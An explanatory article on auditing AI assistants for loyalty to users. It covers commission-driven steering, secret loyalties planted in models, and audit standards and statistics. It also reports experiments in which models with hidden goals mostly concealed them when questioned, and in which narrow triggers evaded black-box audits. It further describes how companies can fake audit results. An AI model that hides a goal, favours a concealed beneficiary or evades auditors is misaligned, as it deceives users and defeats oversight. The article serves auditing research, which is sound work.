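# Third-party audits of AI assistants: testing loyalty to users, and the independence of the auditors

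## What it means to audit an assistant's loyalty

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions or takes actions on a user's behalf, such as comparing products, drafting letters, or booking a trip and paying with a stored card. One company, the provider, trains the model behind the assistant. Often another company, the deployer, builds the product that people use. Both have commercial interests. A third-party audit is an examination against stated criteria by a body that is neither the provider nor its customer. An audit of loyalty examines whose interests the assistant serves when the user's interests differ from a company's.

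Suppose a traveller asks an assistant for a Friday flight from Vienna to Lisbon, as cheap as is reasonable. Two flights fit. One costs €180 and pays the company behind the assistant a €3 commission; the other costs €230 and pays €18. The assistant books the more expensive one and reports that it has found a good option, without showing the traveller the list of flights. This booking alone doesn't prove that the commission influenced the choice. Perhaps the €230 flight leaves at a more convenient time, and the assistant would have picked it without any commission. An auditor has to find out whether commissions influence the assistant's bookings in general, which a single trip can't show.

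### Loyalty, and why disclosure falls short of it

*AI loyalty* (Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, 2020) applies to software the idea of loyalty that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. It defines AI systems as loyal to the degree that their design minimises conflicts of interest, makes the remaining ones transparent and puts the user's interests first. A conflict of interest exists when the provider or deployer gains from something that harms the person relying on the system. The €15 gap between the two commissions creates one even if it never changes a booking. Because the definition covers design as well as conduct, an assistant could book the right flight every time and still fall short if its maker had left in place a reason to book a worse one.

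The paper's criteria for a loyal assistant start with eliminating clear conflicts of interest, such as recommendations that financially benefit the system's creators. The assistant should prominently disclose any conflict that remains. Its goals should be open enough for users or auditors to compare them with the user's own. Ideally, the user could also adjust the balance between priorities such as price and speed.

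Aguirre and colleagues distinguish clear disloyalty, where a worse choice for the user earns the company a kickback, from cases where the user's interests are under-specified. A traveller who never mentioned luggage and gets a fare without a bag has probably met the second kind, so an auditor who counts every disappointing booking as disloyalty will overcount it. Loyalty also has limits. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an assistant that gets its user out of a double-booked dinner by delaying the other guest's plane. Aguirre and colleagues argue that a loyal assistant should reflect its user's own regard for other people, within hard ethical limits, though they concede that this would not restrain a user who has no such regard. An assistant that refuses to lie to an airline for a traveller has therefore not failed a test of loyalty.

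Aguirre and colleagues doubted that disclosing a hidden commission would do much, because companies bury such notices in terms of use that nobody reads or repeat them so often that people dismiss them. They preferred to change how the company earns its money. If revenue depends on whether people use the assistant, as with a subscription, and not on what it does for them, the company has no commission to pursue. They admitted that subscriptions could limit loyal assistants mainly to people who can afford them.

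Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, argue against disclosure for agents, meaning assistants that carry out multistep tasks with little supervision. A notice helps only consumers who have the time, attention and skill to weigh it, and an alternative to switch to. Consumers who use an agent may never see the options it passed over, and may have let it proceed without asking for approval.

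They propose a legal duty of loyalty instead. Developers and deployers would have to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. The duty falls on companies because software has no legal personality and no assets with which to pay a judgment. It would need new legislation or regulation, because courts are unlikely to derive it from the existing law of agency, under which the principal must directly control the agent's actions. The brief sets out four obligations:

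- disclose material commercial relationships, such as referral fees, that could influence the agent's decisions;
- do not steer users toward the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine the users' interests;
- use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to more;
- obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for instance in financial services.

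The duty includes disclosure, but disclosure alone does not satisfy it. Under a disclosure rule, the €230 booking would be acceptable if the company stated that it may earn a commission, but under the duty the company would still be in breach if it had steered the traveller to a materially worse deal. The paper does not specify how much worse counts as material, and an auditor would need a figure before testing anything. The phrase "undisclosed conflicts of interest" also lets a company argue that disclosing a commission is enough. The ban on steering seems to rule out that reading, though a statute would have to be clearer.

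Genasci Smith and colleagues expect private lawsuits to enforce a duty of loyalty poorly, since users can't see a breach and usually lose little from it. Alongside the duty, they recommend verifiable identities for agents, a federal privacy law and compulsory reporting of incidents such as an agent booking a costly partner hotel. They don't recommend independent audits, which looks like a gap, because a company can report a steered booking only if somebody has noticed it. Participants in an April 2025 workshop at Stanford Law School did propose independent "agent audits" and simulated purchases, according to *Defining ‘Loyalty’ for AI Agents*, an account by the American product-testing organisation Consumer Reports. According to the same account, a provider might owe its users a fiduciary's full loyalty, a contractor's limited duties, or nothing beyond a tool that they use at their own risk.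 A company that has taken the last position has made no promise of loyalty for an auditor to check, so the standard has to come from somewhere else.

### Whose interests, and in which part of the system

In the flight case, the traveller wants a suitable seat, and the deployer, perhaps a travel site, wants commission and repeat business. The provider earns money when the site uses its model and may have partners or products of its own to promote. Airlines and advertisers want their products featured, and some live assistants already carry advertising. A government might want the assistant to favour its national airline or, more seriously, to slant political answers its way. One company can hold several of these positions. Amazon runs both a shop and the assistant Alexa for Shopping, and Genasci Smith and colleagues report that users don't learn how the assistant weighs Amazon's products against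 alternatives. The deployer can also be a victim. If the provider has trained its model to favour one airline, the travel site may be as unaware of this as the traveller.

The same €230 booking can also come from different layers of the product. Training may have given the model a leaning toward one airline, which would then carry over into every product that deployers build on it. The system prompt, the instructions that the provider or deployer gives the model before the user's first message, might include a line to prefer partner airlines when fares are close. A deployer can add or delete such a line in a minute.

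Ordinary software between the model and the airlines retrieves flights and ranks them. If that software drops the cheapest fare, at €180, an impartial model will pick the best of what remains and may mistakenly describe it as the cheapest available. An audit also covers the tools and payment terms. The booking tool may connect only to airlines that have signed a contract. A commission schedule doesn't choose flights, but it creates a motive to favor some of them and gives an auditor a good idea of where to look.

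An audit of one layer therefore leaves the others unexamined. An auditor might test the provider's model directly and correctly find no preference among airlines, while the travel site's ranking software removes cheap fares. Testing the finished product captures the combined effect of all the layers but doesn't locate the cause. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor who can only query a system can't tell which subsystems it contains, or study a filter on its inputs or outputs separately from the rest. Locating the cause matters because the layers often belong to different companies. The travel site can't retrain the model, the provider may never have seen the ranking code, and neither company alone can give an auditor access to the whole product.

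### Secret loyalty

The trained model is the layer that outsiders find hardest to inspect, and one kind of favouritism in it is called secret loyalty. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, defines a model as secretly loyal when its outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests and nobody has disclosed this to operators, auditors or users. This actor, called the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary from the research organisation Forethought, states explicitly that somebody must have caused the loyalty on purpose.

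A secret loyalty is both intentional and concealed, which distinguishes it from more ordinary causes of the more expensive booking. If the travel site labels partner flights and states that it lists them first, the preference is open, and Kwon and colleagues think governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with open preferences. If the training text simply contained more praise for one airline, the model's bias is accidental. A commission rule that the deployer wrote into the system prompt is intentional and hidden from the traveller, but it isn't part of the model. It is plainly disloyal without being a secret loyalty, so an auditor who looked only for secret loyalties would miss it.

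Intent is hard to infer from behaviour. In July 2025 Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, turned out to consult Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI called this unintended and attributed it to the model's knowledge of who had made it, but deliberate loyalty could have looked much the same from outside.

Secret loyalties also vary in breadth, which Forethought describes by what activates the loyalty and what the model then does. A model with a narrow loyalty might pick a particular airline only when the request comes from a ministry's email address. A model with a broad one would look for chances to help the airline in every conversation and choose the means itself. Kwon and colleagues see one advantage for the defender. Unlike misalignment that emerges unintentionally in training, a secret loyalty has a specific beneficiary, so an auditor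 can at least list candidates and test for each.

### What makes an examination an audit

AI researchers use the word "audit" loosely. Casper and colleagues define AI audits as structured evaluations of how well models and methods meet specific desiderata, and they reported in January 2024 that no widely adopted norms existed for conducting them. Accountants have such norms. The closest fit is the international standard for assurance on matters other than historical accounts, published by the Malaysian Institute of Accountants as *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022). It requires a practitioner to gather enough good evidence to support a written conclusion about how well something meets a set of criteria. The conclusion must serve people other than the party responsible for the thing being examined. In a loyalty audit, those people would be the assistant's users.

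An audit of an assistant's loyalty depends heavily on its criteria. *The five elements*, guidance from ICAEW, the chartered accountants' institute of England and Wales, calls for criteria that are relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. "The assistant is loyal" does not meet this standard, because two competent examiners could apply it and disagree. Both could test "The assistant's choice of flight does not change when only the commission changes" in the same way, but that criterion is still incomplete because it leaves out what the company does with the traveller's data.

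With reasonable assurance, the practitioner gives a positive opinion. With limited assurance, the practitioner does less work and states only whether anything came to light that suggests a material misstatement. A traveller could easily mistake this weaker conclusion for the stronger one. A practitioner who can't obtain either level, perhaps because the travel site withholds its ranking code, must qualify the conclusion or, if that isn't enough, disclaim any conclusion or withdraw. The standard also excludes consulting, so advising a provider on how to make its assistant more loyal does not count as an audit.

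The remaining element is an independent examiner. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2021), wants auditors to be independent of their clients "both in fact and in appearance". Independence in fact means an objective and unbiased state of mind. When the SEC adopted the two-part standard in 2000, it explained that appearance also matters because others can generally assess a state of mind only through observation. An auditor fails the standard if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude that the auditor could not judge impartially.

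To apply its independence standard, the SEC looks first at whether a relationship gives auditor and client a mutual or conflicting interest, has auditors examine their own work, makes them act as the client's managers or employees, or makes them its advocates. For an AI assistant, the standard would refer to a reasonable user instead of a reasonable investor. A firm that helped design a provider's safeguards against steering and then certified them would be examining its own work, even if its staff were honest. An ordinary audit fee paid by the audited company does not disqualify the auditor, though the collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen later made that arrangement publicly controversial.

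### Levels of access

The evidence an auditor can gather depends on what the company gives it access to. Casper and colleagues distinguish the levels of access below, and the flight examples show what each would mean for a loyalty audit.

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in the flight case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and read outputs | Request many bookings and compare the results |
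| White-box | The model's weights (the numbers that training sets), its internal activity, and the ability to train it further | Examine what happens inside the model when an airline's name appears |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, source code, documentation, deployment details, the company's own test results | Read the system prompt and the ranking code |

Between black-box and white-box access are varying degrees of grey-box access, in which the auditor sees some internal information, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. Another variant lets the auditor run any analysis on the model without copying its weights, which protects the company against leaks. For a loyalty audit, outside-the-box access should also include commission contracts and the staff who negotiated them. Casper and colleagues' list covers how a company develops and deploys its system, but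 doesn't mention payment terms.

Papers define "white-box access" differently. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), another paper on AI auditing, ranks access by how close it brings the auditor to being able to rebuild the system from scratch. It counts source code and the training procedure as part of white-box access, but typically not the training data. Casper and colleagues class all three as outside-the-box access. So an auditor who reports "white-box access" to the travel assistant may or may not have seen the ranking code. Casper and colleagues want auditors to disclose the access they had and the methods they used, because readers can't properly interpret the results without this information.

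## What a finite test can prove about loyalty

An auditor can observe what an assistant recommends but not directly whose interests the recommendation serves. Auditors therefore test the narrower claim that the assistant's advice stays the same when only who benefits changes. They use a matched control, a second test identical to the first except for the feature under study. For instance, an auditor might repeatedly ask the assistant to recommend headphones from a list that includes a pair made by its own provider, then repeat the requests with the same pair under another company's name.

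One such comparison settles little, because an assistant can answer the same question differently each time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025), a study of when models refuse harmful requests, compared single runs of a prompt with the majority result of 20 runs. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, the two agreed only 92.5% of the time. The auditor therefore has to compare probabilities:

gap = P(assistant recommends the product, when its maker benefits) − P(assistant recommends the product, when another company benefits)

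Suppose the assistant recommends its maker's headphones in 124 of 200 trials (62%) and the renamed pair in 100 of 200 (50%). The 12-point gap has a standard error of √(0.62 × 0.38/200 + 0.50 × 0.50/200), or about 4.9 points, which gives a 95% interval (±1.96 standard errors) of about 2 to 22 points. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the assistant might be steering as few as one customer in 50 or more than one in five. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either side would take about 4,700 trials of each version.

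A pass is just as imprecise. If the assistant recommended each version in 100 of 200 trials, the measured gap would be zero, with an interval of about 10 points either side. The auditor could truthfully report no significant difference, yet the assistant might still favour its maker in nearly one conversation in ten. An auditor who wants to certify the absence of steering should set a tolerance in advance, say 3 points, and pass the assistant only if the whole interval falls within it. That takes at least 2,100 trials of each version.

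### Changing only the beneficiary

Even a precisely measured gap can have a cause other than loyalty, because changing a product's name changes how famous it is as well as who profits from it. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models lists of ten skincare products with identical specifications, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. The companies that made the models don't own the real brands, such as CeraVe, so loyalty to a maker doesn't explain the result. If an auditor replaced a provider's famous product with an invented one, even an impartial assistant could show a large gap.

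The real brand's advantage worked mainly as a tiebreaker. When the invented product had better specifications, the models chose the real brand in only 1.7% to 4.6% of trials, depending on the type of product. A test that uses identical products therefore measures favouritism where it harms the user least. An auditor should also include pairs in which the provider's product is clearly worse, since steering there does the most harm. In Chu and Hou's experiments, list order explained 6.5% of the variation in rankings, against 1.2% for the brand, so an auditor who always lists the provider's product first will partly measure the effect of being first.

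Where possible, the auditor should keep the name the same and change only the payment. In the flight example, the auditor could keep both flights and both fares and swap the commissions. That requires access to the deployer's settings or a test copy of the product. Without that access, an auditor can use a rival of similar fame, or run the same test on assistants from other companies. If those assistants also favour the headphones by 12 points, fame is the likelier cause. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) describes another control, in which models received false cues that they were Kingo, a model that doesn't exist. A sudden preference for Kingo could not come from anything the models had already learned about it.

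### How much a clean record rules out

Sometimes a single trial is enough to reveal steering. If the same seat on the same flight is on sale for €180 and €230 on the same terms, and the assistant buys the more expensive ticket, the traveller's preferences can't explain the choice. An auditor can set up many such cases and count the failures.

If an audit finds no failures in n trials, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true failure rate at about 3/n, with 95% confidence. The limit comes from setting (1 − p)ⁿ, the chance of n clean trials in a row at a true failure rate of p, to 5% and solving for p. After 300 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to combining medical studies, warns that seeing no cases of a suspected side effect doesn't show that a treatment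 never causes it.

Ruling out a steering rate of 1 in 10,000 conversations takes about 30,000 trials with no steering. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 10,000 steered conversations. Actual tests are usually much smaller. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

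The rule also assumes that trials are independent and that the auditor recognises every failure. Rewording thirty requests a thousand times each doesn't produce 30,000 independent trials. If the auditor's method catches only half of the steered bookings, the upper limit doubles to 6/n.

A clean record is still strong evidence against frequent steering. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a preprint from a security company's research lab, calculates how far a clean result should shift an auditor's beliefs. On a test of 520 prompts, a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts has a 59% chance of passing without a failure, and one that fails half as often has a 77% chance, so a pass barely distinguishes them. With failure rates of 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, the chances are about 0.5% and 7%, so a pass favours the safer model by nearly 14 to 1.

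Kaur concludes that better-targeted tests are more efficient than longer ones. In her illustration, a method provokes failures in 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One attempt that provokes no failure gives as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 ordinary benchmark prompts would at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. For loyalty, this favours tests with large commissions and users who seem unlikely to check. But the percentages are invented, and an auditor could estimate real ones only by trying the method on models already known to be disloyal.

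To get more information from each query, Jones and colleagues estimate the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour, even if that probability is tiny. They then extrapolate from the ten riskiest queries to forecast the risk over a much larger number of queries. Their forecasts for 90,000 queries, based on a sample of 900, came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their tests on dangerous chemical and biological information. An auditor could estimate the risk of rare steering this way if the test requests resemble those of real users.

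That condition fails if the steering has a trigger that the test set rarely contains, as with the narrow secret loyalties studied in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026). In the earlier example of an assistant that steers only requests from a ministry's email address, suppose that one test request in 1,000 comes from such an address. Then 30,000 clean trials include only about 30 ministry requests, and the assistant could still be steering 10% of them. If no test request comes from a ministry address, the test provides no evidence about how the assistant treats ministry requests.

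Listing the parties an assistant is likely to favour doesn't reveal when it favours them. The auditor could send every test request from a ministry address, but only after thinking of ministries. Twenty yes-or-no features of a request, such as whether it mentions a ministry or is in French, combine in more than a million ways.

### Favouritism that leaves no gap

A matched control can only detect differences in whatever the auditor counts. If an assistant recommends the provider's headphones and the renamed pair equally often, the gap is zero, even if it calls one pair "dependable" and the other "fine for the price", or mentions the short battery life of only one. An auditor can measure these differences too, by counting how often the assistant mentions a known drawback or by asking people to rate the tone without knowing which version they are reading. But each extra measure adds a chance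 of a false alarm. With 20 independent measures at the usual 5% threshold, an impartial assistant has a 64% chance of failing at least one, so the auditor has to choose the measures in advance or apply a stricter threshold.

Omitted options are harder to test for. In the headphone test, the auditor writes the list of options, but a live assistant usually finds its own. If it never retrieves the cheapest flight, swapping the names of the remaining airlines won't reveal the omission. The auditor needs a separate list of the flights available when the assistant searched.

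An assistant can also steer users in a way that doesn't depend on which company benefits. If every airline pays the travel site 8% of the fare, an assistant that pursues commission will prefer expensive tickets from all of them. Swapping airlines will produce a gap of zero, and only changing the commission formula would expose the motive.

Some questions have no agreed best answer, such as whether to renew a subscription or which charity to support. An auditor can still measure a gap, but the gap is harder to interpret because the beneficiary's identity may be a legitimate reason for the advice. For example, headphones from the company that made the user's phone may connect more easily. The auditor would have to decide how much of a change in advice such reasons justify before calling it disloyal.

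### When the company can answer auditors differently

So far we have assumed that the auditor and the customer get answers from the same system. An auditor with only black-box access can't be sure of that. Computer scientists have studied what remote tests can establish when the company may be dishonest, mostly for discrimination by systems that make yes-or-no decisions. The usual measure in this work is the difference between the rates at which two groups of people get a yes, which has the same form as the loyalty gap.

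*The Bouncer Problem* (Le Merrer and Trédan, 2019) begins with a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but tells them it is because of their shoes. A remote service can also decide on forbidden grounds, then construct a harmless rule that would have produced the same decision in that case and give that rule as its explanation. Such a rule always exists, so a single explanation can't prove what the decision was based on. If an auditor asks a travel assistant why it chose the €230 flight, a plausible answer doesn't rule out that it chose the flight for the commission.

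If a bouncer admits one of two people who differ only in skin colour and refuses the other, that proves he is biased, but finding such a pair may take many attempts. Le Merrer and Trédan trained small neural networks on German credit records and swapped four attributes between applicants (employment, age, status as a foreigner, and sex and marital status combined). Swapping all four changed 4.25% of decisions, and swapping only sex and marital status changed 0.27%. At those rates, an outsider would need to test about 70 and 1,100 pairs respectively for a 95% chance of finding one that proves bias. Finding none doesn't prove fairness unless the auditor has tried every possible input. Some hidden behaviours are therefore provably hard for an outside tester to find.

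A company that recognises the auditor's questions can easily fake a good result. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proves that a company can hide a 1-point gap in an audit of 400 questions, split equally between two groups, by changing only two answers. The company in the headphone example could erase its 12-point gap by changing 24. The paper cites a 2025 Reuters report that Meta tracked the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library, then ran the same searches and deleted the ads in Japan.

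Their remedy is to hide from the company which questions count. The company commits to answers for a large pool, perhaps 2,000 questions. The auditor then retrieves 400 of them using private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that keeps the company from learning which answers the auditor reads. The company must now change at least ten answers to reduce the pool's gap by one point, and more to be confident of passing, because it can't predict which 400 the auditor will draw.

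The auditor also includes check questions whose real answers it already knows, for instance from asking them as an ordinary customer. A mismatch on any of them exposes the manipulation. In calculations on three datasets, these questions often roughly doubled the chance of detection, though the chance stayed very small when one group made up only 8% of the cases. Check questions would work less well on an assistant, since even an honest one may answer the same question differently each time. The auditor would have to repeat each question many times and compare how often each answer appears.

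It also helps the auditor to know what an honest answer should look like, as long as the company doesn't know what the auditor expects. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proves that a company that knows the auditor's expectations can always choose answers that look both fair and honest. Even when the auditor kept its reference data private, companies in the paper's simulations could hide differences of 10 to 20 points between groups. With larger audits, of up to 5,000 cases, companies could hide almost no difference in only one of four settings, recognising whether a person in a photo is smiling. That task was comparatively easy, so manipulated answers stood out. By the same logic, a company would find it harder to fake impartial answers about identical airline tickets than about which holiday to take.

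A company can also behave well during the audit and change its system afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) introduced a standard for this problem. An audit is manipulation-proof to within a margin ε if the auditor's estimate is within ε of the true gap for every system the company could switch to without changing its answers to the audited questions. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, show that this standard is very hard to meet for flexible models. If a model can learn any pattern of answers, an auditor can't infer its answer to one question from its answer to another, and no method of choosing questions protects better against manipulation than random sampling. The researchers hope their results will persuade regulators to demand more than black-box access.

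Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how far a company can bias an assistant without changing any decision that the auditor has checked. Suppose an assistant decides whether to recommend each of 10,000 flights, half with high commissions and half with low ones, and currently recommends half of each group. The company would like the assistant to recommend the 2,500 high-commission flights it now rejects and reject the 2,500 low-commission flights it now recommends, which means reversing 5,000 decisions. If the auditor checks 1,000 flights, the company can still reverse at least 4,000 of these decisions, enough to raise the gap between the two groups' recommendation rates from zero to 80 percentage points. If the auditor checks 4,000 flights, the gap can still reach at least 20 points.

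This is a worst case, in which the company can change any unchecked answer at will. In Verma and colleagues' experiments with ordinary classifiers, the increases stayed below the theoretical figures, and they shrank as the audit grew but did not disappear. The calculation also assumes that the auditor never returns with new questions. An auditor who returned posing as an ordinary customer would have a good chance of noticing a gap as large as 80 points.

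## Experiments in which auditors search for planted goals

Researchers run planted-goal experiments to measure how much auditors actually find, since calculations can only show how much they might miss. One team gives a model a hidden goal, and other people or AI systems try to identify it. Because the organisers know the right answer, they can mark each audit as a success or a failure, which nobody can do for a live assistant.

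### Four teams and one hidden goal

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) describes a contest at the AI company Anthropic. The organisers altered Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku model and gave it to four teams who knew nothing about the change.

The hidden goal concerned reward models, which companies use during training to score an assistant's answers in place of human raters. The altered model tended to do whatever it had learned reward models score highly, even if users would not want it. The organisers had invented 52 errors in how reward models score answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate where it doesn't belong and lower scores to answers that advise the user to see a doctor. Although the goal wasn't commercial, it resembled disloyalty because the model's answers served something other than the user,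 and the model generally didn't disclose this when asked.

To succeed, a team had to trace one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, to the scoring errors. It also had to list more than 90% of those errors.

| Team | Access | Result | Working hours until the breakthrough (all members' hours combined) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 1.5 (1.5) |
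| 2 | Weights and training data | Succeeded | 11 (31) |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but no use of sparse autoencoders, a tool for reading internal activity | Succeeded | 6 (10) |
| 4 | Queries only | Failed | More than 14 (more than 70) |

All three successful teams made their breakthrough in the training data. They had received a sample of 4.5 million text sequences, about one in 10,000 of which discussed the scoring errors. Once a team found one of these documents, it could search for the others or ask the model about them.

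Team 1 was a single researcher who used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many separate features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable subject. The researcher gave the model a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviours and looked at which features became active. One of them responded to text about errors in reward models, and the documents that activated it most strongly revealed the goal. The researcher worked in New York and finished in 1.5 hours, before most of the Californian teammates had woken up, so the organisers split the team in two. That time comes from one person on one morning, so it does not show how fast the method usually works.

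Team 3 had the model's weights but never used them. Its members wrote the first words of the model's answers and let the model continue, a technique called prefilling. Among hundreds of these answers, they noticed mentions of reward models and an Oxford study. They were about to search the training data for these terms when they found the documents by searching for the name of an invented person, which happened to recur in them.

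Team 4 came close. When its members asked the model to rate its tendency to flatter and please from 1 to 10, the answers averaged 8.5. But the team never found the cause of the poem habit and identified less than 15% of the behaviours that followed from the goal. Queries alone could have solved the task, since the model described the scoring errors in detail when asked about the Oxford study by name, but Team 4 never learned the name. Marks and colleagues think that without the training data the team had too many explanations to consider. It couldn't rule out, for example, that the company had trained each odd habit separately. An auditor of the travel assistant would face the same difficulty, because a run of expensive bookings could come from a commission rule, a biased training text or a secret loyalty.

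The contest is weak evidence about how much access matters. If access made no difference and exactly one of the four teams failed, there would still be a one-in-four chance that it was Team 4, which had the least access. Team 4 also differed from the others because its members came from outside Anthropic. All the teams spent time on false leads. Some searched for coded messages in the stray facts the model added to its answers, such as the atomic numbers of elements.

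After the contest, Marks and colleagues tested eight auditing techniques themselves, this time knowing the answer. The most awkward result was that an auditor could have repeated the fastest success, Team 1's, without any access to the model under audit. The researchers took the sentence that had led Team 1 to the revealing feature and used it to search the training data, with a small open model that compared texts by meaning. One of the documents came up as the 20th closest match.

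The sparse autoencoder did better than text search when the researchers started from an example of the odd behaviour, such as a recipe with misplaced chocolate, rather than a description of it. This matters for testing loyalty because an auditor usually starts with a suspicious booking and no description of the motive. Marks and colleagues concluded that reading a model's internal activity can help an audit in principle, but that they would need more blind experiments to know whether it helps in practice.

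Among the techniques that need no internal access, the most successful was having the model continue plain text outside the chat format, which revealed crucial information in 11.4% of cases. Prefilled answers mentioned reward models or the training process that uses them in 11% of cases, and having the model write the user's side of the conversation worked in 1.2%. Adding random noise to the model's internal activity raised the share of answers that revealed information, but never above 1%.

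These rates probably make the techniques look more effective than they are, because the training data explicitly stated the information the auditors were looking for. The model produced it 2.4% of the time even when given an empty prompt. A company that had deliberately biased its assistant toward one airline would have no reason to describe this in the training data.

### An AI investigator and 56 models

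Four teams are too few to show which tools work best, and a person who has learned the answer can't repeat the test. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI investigator that could be run thousands of times. It tested the investigator on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it rarely admitted to when questioned.

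Two of the behaviours bear directly on loyalty. In one, the model promoted itself when summarising information. In the other, which the researchers call a secret loyalty, it subtly favoured Russia's geopolitical interests when discussing policy.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a later Anthropic model. It questioned a target until it had written 25,000 tokens (word fragments) and then submitted ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. Another AI model judged whether any were right. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each target with each of 13 sets of tools, or nearly 900 runs per set. The table gives the overall results for nine of the sets.

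| What the investigator could use | Runs with a correct guess |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus prefilling, writing the user's side or continuing plain text (three separate sets) | 34.5–35.0% |
| Chat, plus summaries of test conversations held by Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that wrote many varied prompts for prefilling | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus a helper model that had the target write the user's side in many situations | 53.2% |
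| Chat, plus a helper model that had the target continue many varied plain texts | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment of internal activity meant to make answers more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools only send and receive text. The same methods did not help the investigator when it had to apply them itself. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation, the investigator never used it. A helper that produced 20 or 100 varied prompts at a time made up for this.

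The researchers prepared their targets in four ways, and the gains came mainly from two of these groups, where the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. In the hardest group, nine of the twelve additional tools did worse than ordinary chat, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points. An auditor doesn't know in advance which group a real assistant resembles.

Five of the tools read or altered the target's internal activity. On the easiest group, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on a second group and lowered the success rate on the other two by 3.5 and 3.8 percentage points. Their best result was still worse than the best text-only tools achieved.

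One planted behaviour was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific legislation. In one version of the model with this behaviour, the investigator found it through ordinary chat in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 by picking up internal features related to regulation, which pointed the investigator toward the subject. An activation oracle, an AI model that describes another model's internal activity in words, raised it to 14. Two of the text-only tools with a helper reached 15.

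### Self-promotion was easy to find, loyalty was not

Sheshadri and colleagues report that, using only ordinary chat, the investigator reliably identified self-promotion, flattery and attempts to form an emotional bond with the user. These behaviours appear in everyday answers, so an auditor who asks enough ordinary questions will see them. In a March 2026 post about the benchmark, they write that the secret loyalty was different because ordinary prompting often failed to bring the behaviour out, and the investigator could not identify something it never observed.

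The team tried out designs for its helper tools on twelve models it had set aside for development. These models covered six behaviours, including secret loyalty, so the tools' success on the loyalty models may overstate how well they would work on a loyalty their designers had never seen.

A third behaviour is triggered by the user's identity, which would matter most in a loyalty audit. Models with this behaviour gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chat rarely exposed it, and none of the tools that use internal activity helped. The tool that had the target write the user's side succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, because the target kept generating users who worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the target treated staff of different AI companies and found the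 favouritism.

Unlike in the earlier example of the ministry's email address, the auditor did not have to think of the trigger, because the target supplied it. The method did not work on every version, and a real assistant might not reveal its trigger this way. But this is the benchmark's most useful finding for anyone looking for narrow favouritism, and the method needs no access to the weights.

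*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested whether auditors without internal access could detect a model's planted loyalty to a politician. They found almost nothing until they knew which politician the model favoured, and little even then.

The investigator's overall success rate with plain chat was 35.5%, but the rate varied widely by behaviour. It found one behaviour, withholding help from users who might harm animals, in 60 of 64 runs, and another, agreeing with users who were wrong, in 17 of 64. If an investigator almost never triggers a behaviour, repeating the audit ten times won't help much. Combining different tools can help more. The Petri summaries did worse than chat overall, but with them the investigator detected the agreement with mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs.

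The scoring is also lenient, since a run counts as a success if any one of its ten guesses is right. An audit report that accused a travel site of ten kinds of favouritism, nine of them false, would help nobody and might lead to a lawsuit. And because all 56 targets have a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none.

To measure how often an audit wrongly accuses a model, researchers have to include benign models. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, did so on a small scale at Anthropic. A person working with an automated auditing agent identified three models trained to sabotage the company and flagged neither of two benign ones. But the saboteurs had not been trained to conceal what they did, so the test provides little evidence about whether such an audit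 would detect a deliberately hidden loyalty. With only two benign models, a method that wrongly flagged a third of such models would still have a 44% chance of flagging neither.

### Why inside access helped in one study and not in the other

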